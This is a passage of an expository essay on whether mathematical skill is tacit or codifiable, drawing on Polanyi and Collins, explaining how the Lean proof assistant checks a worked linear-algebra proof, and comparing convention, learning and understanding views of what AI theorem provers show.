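# Proof assistants and AI theorem provers as tests of how codifiable mathematical skill is

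## Mathematical skill, tacit knowledge and proof assistants

A proof assistant is a computer program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language precise enough for a machine to check every step. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024) lists Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath, launched in 1967, and Andrzej Trybulec's Mizar, from 1973, among the earliest. Industry now uses such programs to verify hardware, software and cryptographic protocols. Mathematicians adopted them later, and many chose Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, and mathlib, the large library of formal mathematics that Lean's users write together. AI systems now find proofs too, some in Lean and some in ordinary mathematical prose.

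Proof assistants and AI theorem provers bear on an old dispute about how people learn mathematics. Students get the official content from books and lectures, but they learn much of the craft by working with other mathematicians: which steps a proof may skip, which definition to try first, and when a problem is worth a year's work. This knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully explain it. It was hard to test how much of it could be written down when only people read mathematics, because readers filled gaps with their own tacit knowledge. A proof assistant has no tacit knowledge, so someone has to put in everything it needs to check an argument.

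### Tacit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy in the late 1940s. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the example of cycling. A cyclist in some sense knows how to coordinate the muscular acts that keep her upright, yet if asked what they are, she may have no idea, or a wrong one. Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person relies on many particulars while attending to the whole they make up, and that her performance fails if she attends to the particulars instead, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

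Much of Polanyi's evidence concerns intellectual skills more than physical ones. People can recognize a face without being able to say which features they recognize it by. He notes that the British police had a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture served only as one clue among others. He thought medical students' textbook knowledge of symptoms was useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside. He counted scientific research as the same kind of skill, including the ability to tell good problems from bad ones and to sense that a solution is getting closer.

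He claimed that tacit knowledge can be analysed only in part. Motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill, and trainers find the results useful. Such analysis yields maxims, and applying a maxim well is itself a skill.

Polanyi thought this view applied even to mathematics, which looks like a hard case because mathematicians write their arguments out. According to Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, he admired formal notation and credited it with an immense increase in human powers of thought, but argued that a formal system always needs a person to supplement it. Blum (2010), in *Michael Polanyi*, quotes the passage of *Personal Knowledge* (1958) where Polanyi writes that somebody has to know what the symbols mean, understand the axioms as asserting something, and acknowledge that a proof demonstrates something. In another passage of that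 book, reproduced on nLab's *Michael Polanyi* page, he adds that no single mathematician can fully understand more than a tiny fraction of the subject, so it survives only through a large community "cultivating different parts of the same system of values".

The sociologist Harry Collins came to think that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covered things that differ greatly in how far they can be made explicit. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser, which American laboratories already had working. Nobody succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact. The philosopher Tim Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* retells the episode and notes that the laser's top lead had to be short because its inductance mattered. Early builders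 made the lead short by copying working designs, without necessarily knowing that this mattered.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason, for example because someone is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to hear. Anyone who has it can make it explicit, at least a bit at a time, and much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. *Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like the cyclist's knowledge of how to balance. According to Polanyi's formula, when the bicycle tilts by an angle α at speed v, the cyclist must steer towards that side on a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by that formula, but Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might, so he counts somatic knowledge as explicable in principle.

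*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and Collins sees no way to make it explicit by small steps from current knowledge. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because the standard comes from the life of the people who eat the bread. He adds that he is not predicting the future, and that some genius may yet explain social life.

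Both halves of this scheme have critics. Stephen Turner, in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), argues that Collins's evidence concerns only what passes between people, which does not establish that a group holds any knowledge as a group. This matters for mathematics because a learner could acquire the skill more easily if it needed only the traces of many interactions than if it had to belong to the group. Thornton objects that Collins conflates a task with a person's knowledge of it. A robot that rides a bicycle by formula shows something about riding, but the human rider is no more able to explain how she does it.

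Collins's division of tacit knowledge is still useful for thinking about mathematics. An expert who leaves out a lemma because everyone in her seminar knows it has relational knowledge, which she could state if someone questioned her patiently. Her sense that one theorem is interesting and another merely true looks more like the baker's knowledge. Collins stresses that the kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them, so introspection is a poor guide to which parts of a skill could be written down with enough patience.

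### What it could mean to codify a skill

A skill is *stateable* if someone can write it as rules that a person or program could follow. It is *checkable* if an explicit procedure can test its product, even if nobody can say how the maker produced it. It is *learnable from records* if a learner can acquire it from texts, examples and scored attempts, without working beside a practitioner. People who argue over whether mathematics is codifiable often differ in which of these they mean.

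Baking bread shows that being checkable, statable as rules and learnable from records are different properties of a skill. A baker who tears off 800 grams of dough by hand every time has a skill that a scale can check, though she may be unable to state how she does it. A bread machine follows stated rules to the gram and the minute, but no instrument can measure whether the loaf is good. Now suppose the bakery has kept photographs of ten thousand loaves together with customers' ratings. A newcomer who studies these records may learn to predict the ratings well, even though nobody has a rule for what makes a loaf good and the only test is what customers think.

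A skill can be stateable or checkable without being learnable from records. Suppose a baker feeds her sourdough starter at five in the morning because her kitchen is cold. She could explain this in a sentence but has never thought to, so nobody will learn it from her recipe book. A novice whose loaves all come out flat can measure each one with a ruler, but he cannot work out from a hundred identical failures which habit of his hands to change. He needs someone beside him to learn that.

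A neural network that proves theorems got its skill from proofs that people wrote and from its own attempts, scored by a checker. Its success shows that the skill was learnable, but not that anyone has written it down. In a discussion in Manchester in October 1949, whose minutes Blum published, Polanyi held that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. Alan Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet, and that it would be impossible to find the program inside even quite a simple machine. That nobody has yet stated a skill is therefore weak evidence that no statement of it exists, and having a machine with the skill is not the same as having the statement.

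One could object that a network is a program, so its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the rules. Collins counts building a machine as a way of making knowledge explicit. But his reason is that nobody would build a machine without being able to use and interpret it, and that fits a bread machine much better than a neural network. Engineers understand the training procedure, but so far they can tell very little from the weights about why the network tried one lemma rather than another. Thornton's complaint also applies, since a mathematician learns nothing about how she finds proofs from the bare fact that a network also finds them.

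### How a proof assistant works

A paper proof differs from its version in a proof assistant more than most people expect. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) observe in *Thinking Machines* that the difference hardly depends on how careful the author was, because even highly rigorous prose typically omits large amounts of logical detail. A proof assistant fills in this detail in stages.

A proof assistant is built on a formal language. In Lean, every expression has a type, which specifies what sort of thing it is. For example, `x : V` declares that x is an element of V. Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is an expression whose type is that statement. Checking a proof is therefore the same kind of operation as checking that a formula makes sense.

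Mathematicians don't write at that level of detail, and wouldn't want to. Avigad (2023), in *The design of mathematical language*, lists what ordinary texts leave to the reader. A dot between x and y may stand for multiplication in any structure, and the reader works out which from what x and y are. The symbol 2 can stand for an integer, a real number or a matrix with 2s down its diagonal, and in arithmetic modulo 2 it equals 0. A writer may multiply an array with six columns by a vector that stacks two vectors of length three, and readers see that the product makes sense without noticing that they have added three and three.

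Lean fills such things in through *elaboration*, which infers the types of expressions, supplies arguments that the user left implicit, and inserts conversions, for example when an integer appears where a real number is needed. To build this, developers had to turn mathematicians' unconscious reading habits into a program, so those habits can be stated, at least as far as the program reproduces them. Avigad thinks the work is unfinished, because mathematicians make some identifications without being aware of it.

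*Tactics* automate inference, much as elaboration automates reading. A tactic is a command that carries out a step of proof or a whole routine argument. Some tactics apply a single logical rule, while others handle a specific kind of problem. For example, `ring` proves equations in commutative rings, and `linarith` handles linear arithmetic. The widely used `simp` simplifies expressions with a database of equations that the library's contributors have marked as suitable. Each mark therefore reflects somebody's judgement about which way of rewriting a formula makes it simpler. A user who is stuck can leave a hole in the proof with the command `sorry`, and Lean warns about it until somebody fills it.

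The tactics' output goes to the *kernel*, the small program that accepts or rejects each finished proof by the rules of the formal system. The kernel applies the same test whether a student, a tactic or a neural network found the proof, even if nobody can describe the method used. Proof assistants thus make proofs strictly checkable while leaving open how people find them.

### One proof, written twice

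Avigad and colleagues illustrate all this with a fact from a first course in linear algebra, that eigenvectors of a linear map with different eigenvalues are linearly independent. A vector space is a collection of objects, called vectors, that one can add together and multiply by numbers, called scalars. A linear map f preserves both operations. An eigenvector of f is a nonzero vector u that f only rescales, so that f(u) = pu for some scalar p, its eigenvalue. Two vectors u and w are linearly independent if au + bw = 0 only when a and b are both 0.

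In prose the proof takes a few lines. Let f(u) = pu and f(w) = qw, with p ≠ q, and suppose that

au + bw = 0.

Applying f and using linearity gives

pau + qbw = 0,

while multiplying the original equation by q gives

qau + qbw = 0.

The difference of the last two equations is (p − q)au = 0. Neither p − q nor u is zero, so a = 0. Exchanging the roles of u and w gives b = 0 in the same way.

Most readers with the background would call that complete. In Lean, with the letters changed to match, the statement alone looks like this:

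```
variable [Field K] [AddCommGroup V] [Module K V]

example (f : V →ₗ[K] V) (p q : K) (hpq : p ≠ q)
    (u w : V) (hu₀ : u ≠ 0) (hw₀ : w ≠ 0)
    (hu : f u = p • u) (hw : f w = q • w) :
    ∀ a b : K, a • u + b • w = 0 → a = 0 ∧ b = 0 := by
```

Names such as `hpq` are labels for assumptions. The Lean version also makes explicit several things that the prose left out. The scalars belong to a field K, a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero. The word "suppose" in the prose meant "for every a and b", which Lean writes as `∀ a b : K`. The same expression declares a and b to be scalars, which the prose left implicit. The prose used 0 for both the zero vector in au + bw = 0 and the zero scalar in a = 0. The Lean text does too, and elaboration determines which is meant from the surrounding types. The prose also set letters side by side both for a product of scalars and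 for a scalar times a vector, whereas the dot in `a • u` always means a scalar acting on a vector.

The proof follows:

```
  intro a b hab
  have :=
    calc (p - q) • a • u
        = (a • p • u + b • q • w) - q • (a • u + b • w) := by module
      _ = f (a • u + b • w) - q • (a • u + b • w) := by simp [hu, hw]
      _ = 0 := by simp [hab]
  simp_all [sub_eq_zero]
```

The command `intro` fixes an arbitrary a and b and gives the assumption au + bw = 0 the name `hab`. A chain of three equalities follows, each with a short justification. The tactic `module` proves the first by rearrangement alone. This rearrangement requires pa and ap to be the same scalar, and in the prose one replaced the other without comment.

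The next equality corresponds to the step justified by "using linearity" in the prose proof. Avigad and colleagues explain what `simp` does there: f of a sum becomes the sum of the values, a scalar comes out in front of f once for each vector, and the two eigenvector assumptions replace f(u) with pu and f(w) with qw. The last equality replaces au + bw with 0, and for that Lean needs the facts that f(0) = 0 and that q times 0 is 0. The prose proof had already used f(0) = 0 when it applied f to both sides of an equation and left 0 on the right.

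The closing line, `simp_all`, simplifies the goal and all the assumptions using one another. It needs the facts that p − q is zero only if p equals q, and that a scalar times a vector is zero only if the scalar or the vector is zero. The exchange of u and w never appears. Once a is 0, the original assumption reduces to bw = 0, and since w is not zero, b must be 0.

Some of these omissions matter mathematically, as the article shows by weakening the proof's assumptions. The proof never divides by a scalar, so it may not need a field. If the user assumes only a ring, where division may fail and the order of multiplication may matter, Lean reports an error at the first rearrangement, which needs the scalars to commute. With commutativity restored, the final step still fails, because over some rings a nonzero scalar can send a nonzero vector to zero. Once the user rules that out too, the original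 proof works unchanged. The experiment yields a more general theorem and shows exactly which unstated facts the prose argument relied on.

Every omission in this example was relational in Collins's sense, meaning that any teacher could have supplied it on request. But the fact is elementary, and the article's extension of it from two eigenvectors to arbitrary families is more telling. The mathematicians find that the library already contains such a theorem, stated using its own definition of an eigenvector, and conclude that this is the version they had wanted all along. The kernel would have accepted either version, so preferring one took a sense of how other people would want to use the result.

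### The parts of mathematical practice

Proving is thus one activity among several, and a result about one of them may settle nothing about the rest. Mathematicians also

- follow conventions, writing in a form and at a level of generality that colleagues can use;
- state things, which means finding a precise sentence that says what they had in mind (the kernel tests a proof against the sentence as written, whether or not it is the intended one);
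- explain, so that other people see why a theorem holds;
- choose problems and concepts, deciding what is worth proving and which definitions to build on.

Of these activities, proving has by far the clearest test. Avigad notes that formal rules determine whether a formula is well formed and whether an inference is justified, but not which definitions are good or which of the countless permissible next steps deserves attention. Blum quotes a footnote from a 1939 paper in which Turing made a similar distinction. He wrote that he was treating the mathematician's job as deciding whether propositions are true or false, and leaving aside the "most important faculty", that of picking out topics of interest. The mathematician Max Newman returned to the question at the Manchester discussion ten years later. Polanyi had argued from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal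 system for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, that minds can do things machines cannot. Newman answered that Gödel's unprovable statements follow a definite rule, so a machine could produce them too. He was more interested in whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

Theoretical alignment research tries to make AI systems safe through definitions, arguments and proofs more than experiments, so the work includes deciding what theorems should say as well as proving them. If those decisions depend on tacit skill that no procedure can check, AI systems that are very good at proving theorems might still leave the decisions to people, or make them badly without anyone noticing.

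## Three views of what the machine results show

By late 2026 few mathematicians doubted that AI systems could prove hard theorems, or that a program like Lean could check the proofs. They disagreed about what this showed about mathematical skill. Some thought mathematicians could make their practice explicit, and that what looked tacit was mostly convention nobody had needed to spell out. Others thought much of the skill would never be written down, but that machines acquired it anyway from examples and feedback. A third group saw proofs as a by-product of mathematics and held that its core is understanding and judgement, which people have and a collection of checked proofs does not supply.

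The three views are the convention view, the learning view and the understanding view. The convention view amounts to the claim that mathematical skill can be stated, and the learning view to the claim that it can be learned from records. The understanding view is harder to classify in these terms, because its holders mostly doubt that the skill machines have shown is the one that matters. Many of the people discussed below hold a mixture of these views.

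### The convention view

Patrick Massot, a mathematician at Paris-Saclay, has spent years formalizing mathematics in Lean. In *Why formalize mathematics?*, Massot (2021) finds explanation a more compelling reason to formalize than the near-certainty computers give that a proof is correct. Anyone who writes a proof has to guess what the readers already know and how much detail they want, and he considers this hopeless unless there is exactly one intended reader. Other readers get too much detail or too little, and those who get too little have to ask someone.

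The things they have to ask about are ordinary. An assumption that governs a whole paper may be stated many pages away or not at all. The definition of "compact" includes an extra condition in some countries and fields but not in others. Authors treat one kind of object as another, such as natural numbers as rationals, without mentioning the map from the first to the second. They also write "by Lemma X it suffices to prove" without saying what they applied the lemma to. Lean accepts a statement only when it can reconstruct the missing assumptions and maps, which anyone can then inspect.

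Massot's example is the theorem that if a function f is continuous at x₀ and a sequence u converges to x₀, then the values f(uₙ) converge to f(x₀). Partway through the proof one has the fact

for every x, if |x − x₀| < δ then |f(x) − f(x₀)| < ε,

and wants |f(uₙ) − f(x₀)| < ε. The user tells Lean to apply the fact, and Lean returns a new goal, |uₙ − x₀| < δ. An author on paper must decide whether it is obvious that uₙ has taken the place of x. In Lean nobody has to decide, since a reader who does not see it can look it up. Massot hopes for documents in which every reader unfolds as much detail as she likes, all the way down to the axioms.

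Such documents would supply part of what apprentices now learn from their teachers. They might also preserve knowledge that is being lost. Massot mentions Michael Freedman's classification of certain four-dimensional spaces, whose original papers addressed specialists who already knew the theory well. Those specialists are getting old, and young people do not learn the details. On the convention view, all of this knowledge could have been put into words, but the specialists wrote for one another and left out what they all knew.

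Massot makes a similar case about learning to write proofs, which students mostly do by imitation. He thinks teachers could state much of this skill explicitly. Students confuse forming a statement, using it and proving it. They write the symbol ⇒, which means "if … then", where they mean "hence", or write "there exists an x" when they mean that one exists and they are now fixing it. A proof assistant keeps these apart, so each logical symbol comes with a definite next move. For example, a proof that something holds for every positive ε starts by fixing an ε. Students also see which steps the form of the goal dictates and which take some initiative, such as choosing which value to apply an assumption to. A teacher can write the dictated steps on the board as rules, but Massot offers no rules for the steps that take initiative.

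Spelling out a habit can also improve the mathematics. Analysts work with many kinds of limit, including limits of sequences, limits of functions at a point, one-sided limits and limits at infinity. On paper they prove a lemma for one kind, say that "the other cases are similar," and rely on the reader's experience to supply the rest. Massot says that a quick count finds thousands of such variants, far too many to write out. People who formalize analysis therefore use *filters*, a single notion that covers all these limits, and replace the appeal to experience with a definition and theorems about it. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who rewrote much of mathematics in a uniform axiomatic style, had introduced filters into their treatise decades earlier but made little use of them.

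The number theorist Alex Kontorovich had a more practical reason for turning to formalization. Proofs in his field run to scores of pages and combine many lemmas, each valid only for certain ranges of its parameters, and one wrong minus sign can invalidate the whole result. He wanted software that would do for reasoning what computer algebra does for calculation. But in *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) reports that he could not yet even state in Lean most of the theorems he cared about, because the library lacked the necessary background. He models new mathematics and formal libraries as both growing exponentially, with the libraries growing at a lower rate, so formalization never catches up unless AI speeds it up.

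AI has since sped up formalization. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh 2026) reports that AI systems had formalized all of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by October 2026. This is mixed evidence for the convention view. It suggests that every step of even very advanced arguments can be spelled out, but the AI systems learned to do this from examples, and nobody has written down the rules they use.

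Kontorovich argues that AI should not skip formal proofs and write only ordinary prose ones. If each step of an argument is right with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, an argument of 1,000 steps is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. He expects AI systems to get much better than that, but he still would not rely on one that wrote a hundred papers a day, ninety-nine of them correct, because he would have to check all hundred to find the bad one.

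Mathematicians decide which human-written papers to trust by looking at the quality of the exposition, whether the author handles the awkward cases, and whether the claims are plausible given what else is known. This is a tacit skill, and Kontorovich thinks it fails when a single system produces every paper with the same polish. He would much rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he could read the formal statements well enough to be sure they expressed what he wanted. So he values explicit proofs partly because he thinks tacit judgment doesn't work on these machine-written papers.

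The convention view accounts best for how mathematicians state, check and explain results, and much less well for how they get the idea for a proof. Massot does not claim otherwise. He describes research as alternating between fuzzy and clear thinking, and wants to keep both. In 2021 he called computer help with creating new theorems "mostly science fiction". Such help now exists, but it came from systems that learn.

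### The learning view

In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to a puzzle about automation. Programmers had automated work whose steps they could write down, such as bookkeeping, but struggled with tasks that people do easily and cannot explain, such as recognizing a chair. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* describes two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough, as they do in a factory, or they can give a machine many examples and let it work out for itself how to recognize a chair. At the time, Autor found the results of machine learning uneven.

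The second method soon did far better. In 2021 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati wrote in Communications of the ACM that AI had moved from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge. Computers could play chess and follow the rules of expert systems long before they could recognize a cat, which they learned to do once the internet had made labelled pictures plentiful. Kambhampati explains how the learning view is supposed to work but doesn't endorse it. He called this development "Polanyi's revenge" to complain that researchers had begun to make machines learn from data even where people had good explicit knowledge to give them.

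Automated theorem proving developed the same way. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how early provers searched for proofs using rules of thumb that mathematicians had written by hand. Human mathematicians choose among the enormous number of possible steps with the help of what the lectures call an ineffable "mathematical intuition", a vague sense of which directions are promising. Nobody can program this sense directly. But a library of proofs records many thousands of steps chosen by people who had it, and a neural network can learn from those steps as well as from its own scored attempts.

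This position grants Polanyi more than it may seem to. People usually conflate the claim that those who have tacit knowledge cannot state it with the claim that others can get it only through experience. *Tacit knowledge and future work debate* (2019) opens with a dictionary definition that covers only the second claim, describing knowledge that people get from personal experience and not from teaching or books. The second claim seems to follow from the first, because if a master cannot say what she knows, no book can contain it, and her apprentice has to learn by watching her.

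On the learning view, the master cannot say what she knows, but a book can still contain it. A book of ten thousand proofs contains at least ten thousand well-chosen lemmas, even though it gives no rule for choosing them. A human student cannot get through that many and might not notice what the good choices have in common, so she works through a few dozen and relies on a teacher to point out what matters. Apprenticeship may therefore be how people cope with having seen few examples. If so, a learner that can study vastly more examples, and make millions of scored attempts of its own, could do without it. Stephen Turner's criticism of Collins lends some support to this view, since it leaves open the possibility that a learner needs only the traces of other people's interactions and not a place in the group.

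*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) defends a stronger version, that tacit knowledge is impossible in principle to write down, rather than just too extensive. Better recording tools and more computing power would therefore not solve the problem. Here the learning view and the convention view do conflict, since Massot's programme assumes that the knowledge can be written down with enough patience. The evidence that this is impossible is mostly that nobody has yet produced rules a person could follow, and Turing's reply to Polanyi in Manchester applies here too.

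The learning view also has a weakness, because a machine needs records to learn from and scores to train against. Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao point out in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians publish the proofs that succeeded and leave out most of the trial and error that led to them, so the literature is a poor record of some parts of the work. Motivation, heuristics and the choice of strategy are also harder to verify than a deduction, which makes it harder to train a machine on them by trial and reward. A machine might therefore become superb at proving theorems but stay mediocre at work that can't be scored.

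Alessandro Della Corte, a professor at Camerino, doubts that future mathematics can be learned from past mathematics alone. In *All the math we will not see* (2026), he imagines today's AI technology in Babylon in 600 BC, with only Egyptian and Babylonian mathematics to train on. He doubts that anyone would expect this system to derive Archimedes' results on floating paraboloids on its own. He also thinks a system from the London of 1550 would not come up with forcing, a method in modern set theory. He argues that mathematics is not an extrapolation from what came before, because some of its novelties come from practical needs, some from negotiation among mathematicians and some from the taste of a period.

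The thought experiment is good, but it compares a single machine with two thousand years of civilization. No Babylonian would have invented forcing either. Forcing took many generations of people who argued with one another and ran into new practical problems, and a fair test would give the machines similar opportunities. Della Corte's argument counts against the idea that a fixed archive contains everything a mathematician needs, but it is less convincing as an argument that machines could never contribute to the kind of history he describes.

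### The understanding view

The topologist William Thurston would have objected to how both views frame the matter. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He chose not to start with how they prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a huge computation to prove that four colours suffice for any map, and the proof caused an uproar. Thurston thought the uproar had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. People wanted to understand why it was true, and the computation did not help them. He compared them with beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the printout.

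Thurston meant more by understanding than knowing definitions and proofs. A person can think of the derivative of a function as the slope of a tangent, as a rate of change, as the best linear approximation near a point, or as what one sees through a microscope of ever higher power. Thurston remembered absorbing each of these as something new and then working to reconcile it with the others. He warned that the differences between them start to disappear when they are turned into formal definitions. This is a difficulty for the convention view, since a formal library could contain a good definition of the derivative and none of these ways of thinking about it. But Thurston managed to state each of them in a sentence, so the ideas can be at least partly put into words, even if a student has to add something for herself.

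Thurston also observed that one expert can often explain a new proof to another in the same subfield within minutes, while a lecture on it takes an hour and a written version runs to fifteen or twenty pages that take hours or days to read. Face to face, people draw, gesture and interrupt, and the speaker can address the point where the listener is stuck. As a graduate student, Thurston learned what counted as known by asking around. Some accepted facts had no written source, and experts knew that some published theorems were false. In the fields he knew best, written documents supported the community's knowledge but "were not really primary".

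Thurston's most telling evidence comes from his own career. Early on, he proved a series of dramatic theorems about *foliations*, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual forbidding style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, though he thought it still had interesting questions. Graduate students had heard that he was solving all its problems, and his papers were too hard to learn from. Later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much of his effort on lectures and on notes that he mailed to about 1,200 people, and a community grew up around the subject. A machine that proves theorems too fast and explains them too little could presumably damage a field as his early work did.

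A 1979 paper by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, is a precursor of this view. It criticized the hope of proving computer programs correct. It argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it, generalize it and use the result elsewhere, exposing mistakes in the process. It claimed that nobody would do this with a long, tedious formal verification, and that people would therefore have no good reason to believe one.

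This is now a weak argument about correctness, because a small, well-tested kernel can check a proof that no human will ever read. But when readers retell and simplify a proof, they not only catch mistakes but also learn what it is useful for. The number theorist Andrew Granville adds, in the Quanta Magazine interview *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023), that mathematicians gain much of their understanding by struggling with proofs. If he is right, people could end up understanding less if machines do that work for them.

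David Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, argues from his own work that proving is often the easy part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) ranks Theorem 0.5, from an old preprint, as his second-best result. Finding the exact statement and proving it were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that there ought to be "something like Theorem 0.5" and inventing the concepts that made it easy to express. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but he then used one of its definitions to solve a well-known conjecture, which permanently raised his standing. Bessis thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he got the credit.

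Bessis distinguishes *official math*, the derivation of theorems from axioms, from *secret math*, the intuitions and mental techniques that mathematicians rely on but rarely discuss. Mathematicians get jobs for their official math, so an AI system that outperforms them at it could wreck their careers without affecting the part of the subject that Bessis values.

*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) considers what would have happened if a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, a few years before Wiles proved it. It argues that mathematicians would have known the theorem was true but would still have had to find the ideas that make Wiles's proof valuable. Many mathematicians would probably agree. But the example depends on the proof being opaque, and not every machine proof will necessarily be.

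After OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede turned these ideas into an explicit argument in *After Math* (2026). They distinguish a *logical* proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. In the past nobody could produce a huge logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it, but AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. They conclude that an answer, even a certified one, is not yet a solution, and that mathematics would be more than solving problems even if machines gave us solutions.

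De Toffoli and Duede apply the distinction in both directions. An argument can be full of ideas and fail to establish its conclusion, and their example is a famous complaint about Thurston's own work. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn accused him of holding up a field with a major insight whose proofs were incomplete. De Toffoli and Duede want a proof to both provide ideas and establish its conclusion. Still, part of their conclusion is a decision about how to use the word "solution". Someone who wanted to know whether the equations of fluid flow can break down now knows, whether or not the result counts as a "solution". The disagreement that matters is about whether people can get ideas out of what the machine produced. They made the same argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written after AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and added that an intelligible proof lets each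 reader check the result without having to trust anybody.

Mathematicians were stressing understanding before machines began to beat them at proofs, so this view did not begin as a reaction to the machines. Thurston argued for the importance of understanding more than thirty years ago. In *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis recalls that in April he urged colleagues to decide what they would say about an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis before one existed.

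A better objection is that the evidence is mostly testimony from exceptional people. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn warned Thurston that a mathematician as powerful as he was should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. Others might need a rigorous text to learn what he could pick up informally. In *As Thurston Says?* (2020), Hanna and Larvor compare his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who work with computers and describe a very different practice. So, as Thurston himself suspected, the view that documents only support what the experts know may be true of geometry but much less true of algebra.

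### Ability to judge and authority to judge

The understanding view contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that machines cannot judge which problems, concepts and proofs matter, and the other is that what matters in mathematics is by definition for people to decide. A person can consistently hold either claim without the other, because the first concerns ability and the second authority. Similarly, a patient has the right to choose his treatment even if his doctor can better predict which one he will be glad of in a year.

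Bessis's story about Theorem 0.5 raises a question about ability, namely whether a machine could sense, as he did, that there was a theorem to be found. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a claim about authority. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians could long avoid discussing what was valuable, because whoever proved a hard theorem had usually done something significant too. Now that machines can produce proofs on demand, he argues, the community has to decide openly what it considers good research. AI can help explore and evaluate the options, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". He calls this point categorical, since people are the reference point and not competitors in a race.

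This also lets him answer the charge that mathematicians keep changing the standard machines must meet. If somebody invented alchemy, he says, nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold the same day. It likewise makes sense to value theorems differently when proofs become easy to produce.

The mathematical physicist John Baez has endorsed a more personal version of the same idea. Baez (2026) quotes the mathematician Matilde Marcolli, who sees mathematics as both a language for making sense of reality and a form of self-expression, like the arts. On this view, she writes, AI systems that solve problems become "essentially irrelevant". Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, includes human purposes in her account of progress. In her *checklist model*, mathematics advances by settling a list of major problems, while in her *generative encounter model* it is open-ended, and people can, for now, negotiate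 its direction according to what they want from it.

No test of ability can support or undermine Braverman's claim about authority. Suppose researchers asked an AI system to rank a thousand open questions, waited ten years, and found that its ranking predicted what mathematicians came to value better than any panel of experts had. That would be strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot judge what matters. Braverman could accept the result and keep his claim, because the test used mathematicians' own later verdict as its standard. A poor ranking would not strengthen his case either. His claim therefore has no implications for how much of mathematical taste is tacit or learnable.

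The authority to decide is worth having only if the people who hold it understand the options. People can keep that authority and still become so used to accepting a machine's suggestions that they no longer decide anything. Braverman warns against blind deference to automated outputs, and he thinks a community can serve as a credible reference point only when plenty of its members are doing mathematics themselves.

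His argument also depends, as he says, on most theorems having no direct practical use. When a theorem does have a practical use, the community cannot simply decide that it matters. Suppose engineers want a theorem to guarantee that a controller will never overheat a reactor. They choose the goal, but whether the theorem's assumptions hold in the reactor is a matter of fact, and a machine may be better than people at spotting an assumption that fails.

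The word "understanding" is similarly ambiguous. Thurston italicized "people" when he said what mathematicians are for, and by that definition a machine's understanding would not count, however good it was. The chapter *Mathematical understanding* argues instead that a theory of understanding should be a theory of abilities to think and reason mathematically. On that account, one can test whether a machine understands mathematics by finding out what it can do.

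### Two mixed positions

Klowden and Tao accept much of what Thurston said about proofs. They write that experienced mathematicians notice a "smell" in an argument before checking any steps. A good smell comes partly from a sense of which parts contain the main difficulty and which are routine. Human authors also surround the deductive core of a proof with a "penumbra" of motivation, heuristics and hints about what else the method might do, and they do this without much effort. A machine trained only for formal correctness might leave the penumbra out. Its proofs would then be "odorless", passing every check but teaching the reader surprisingly little.

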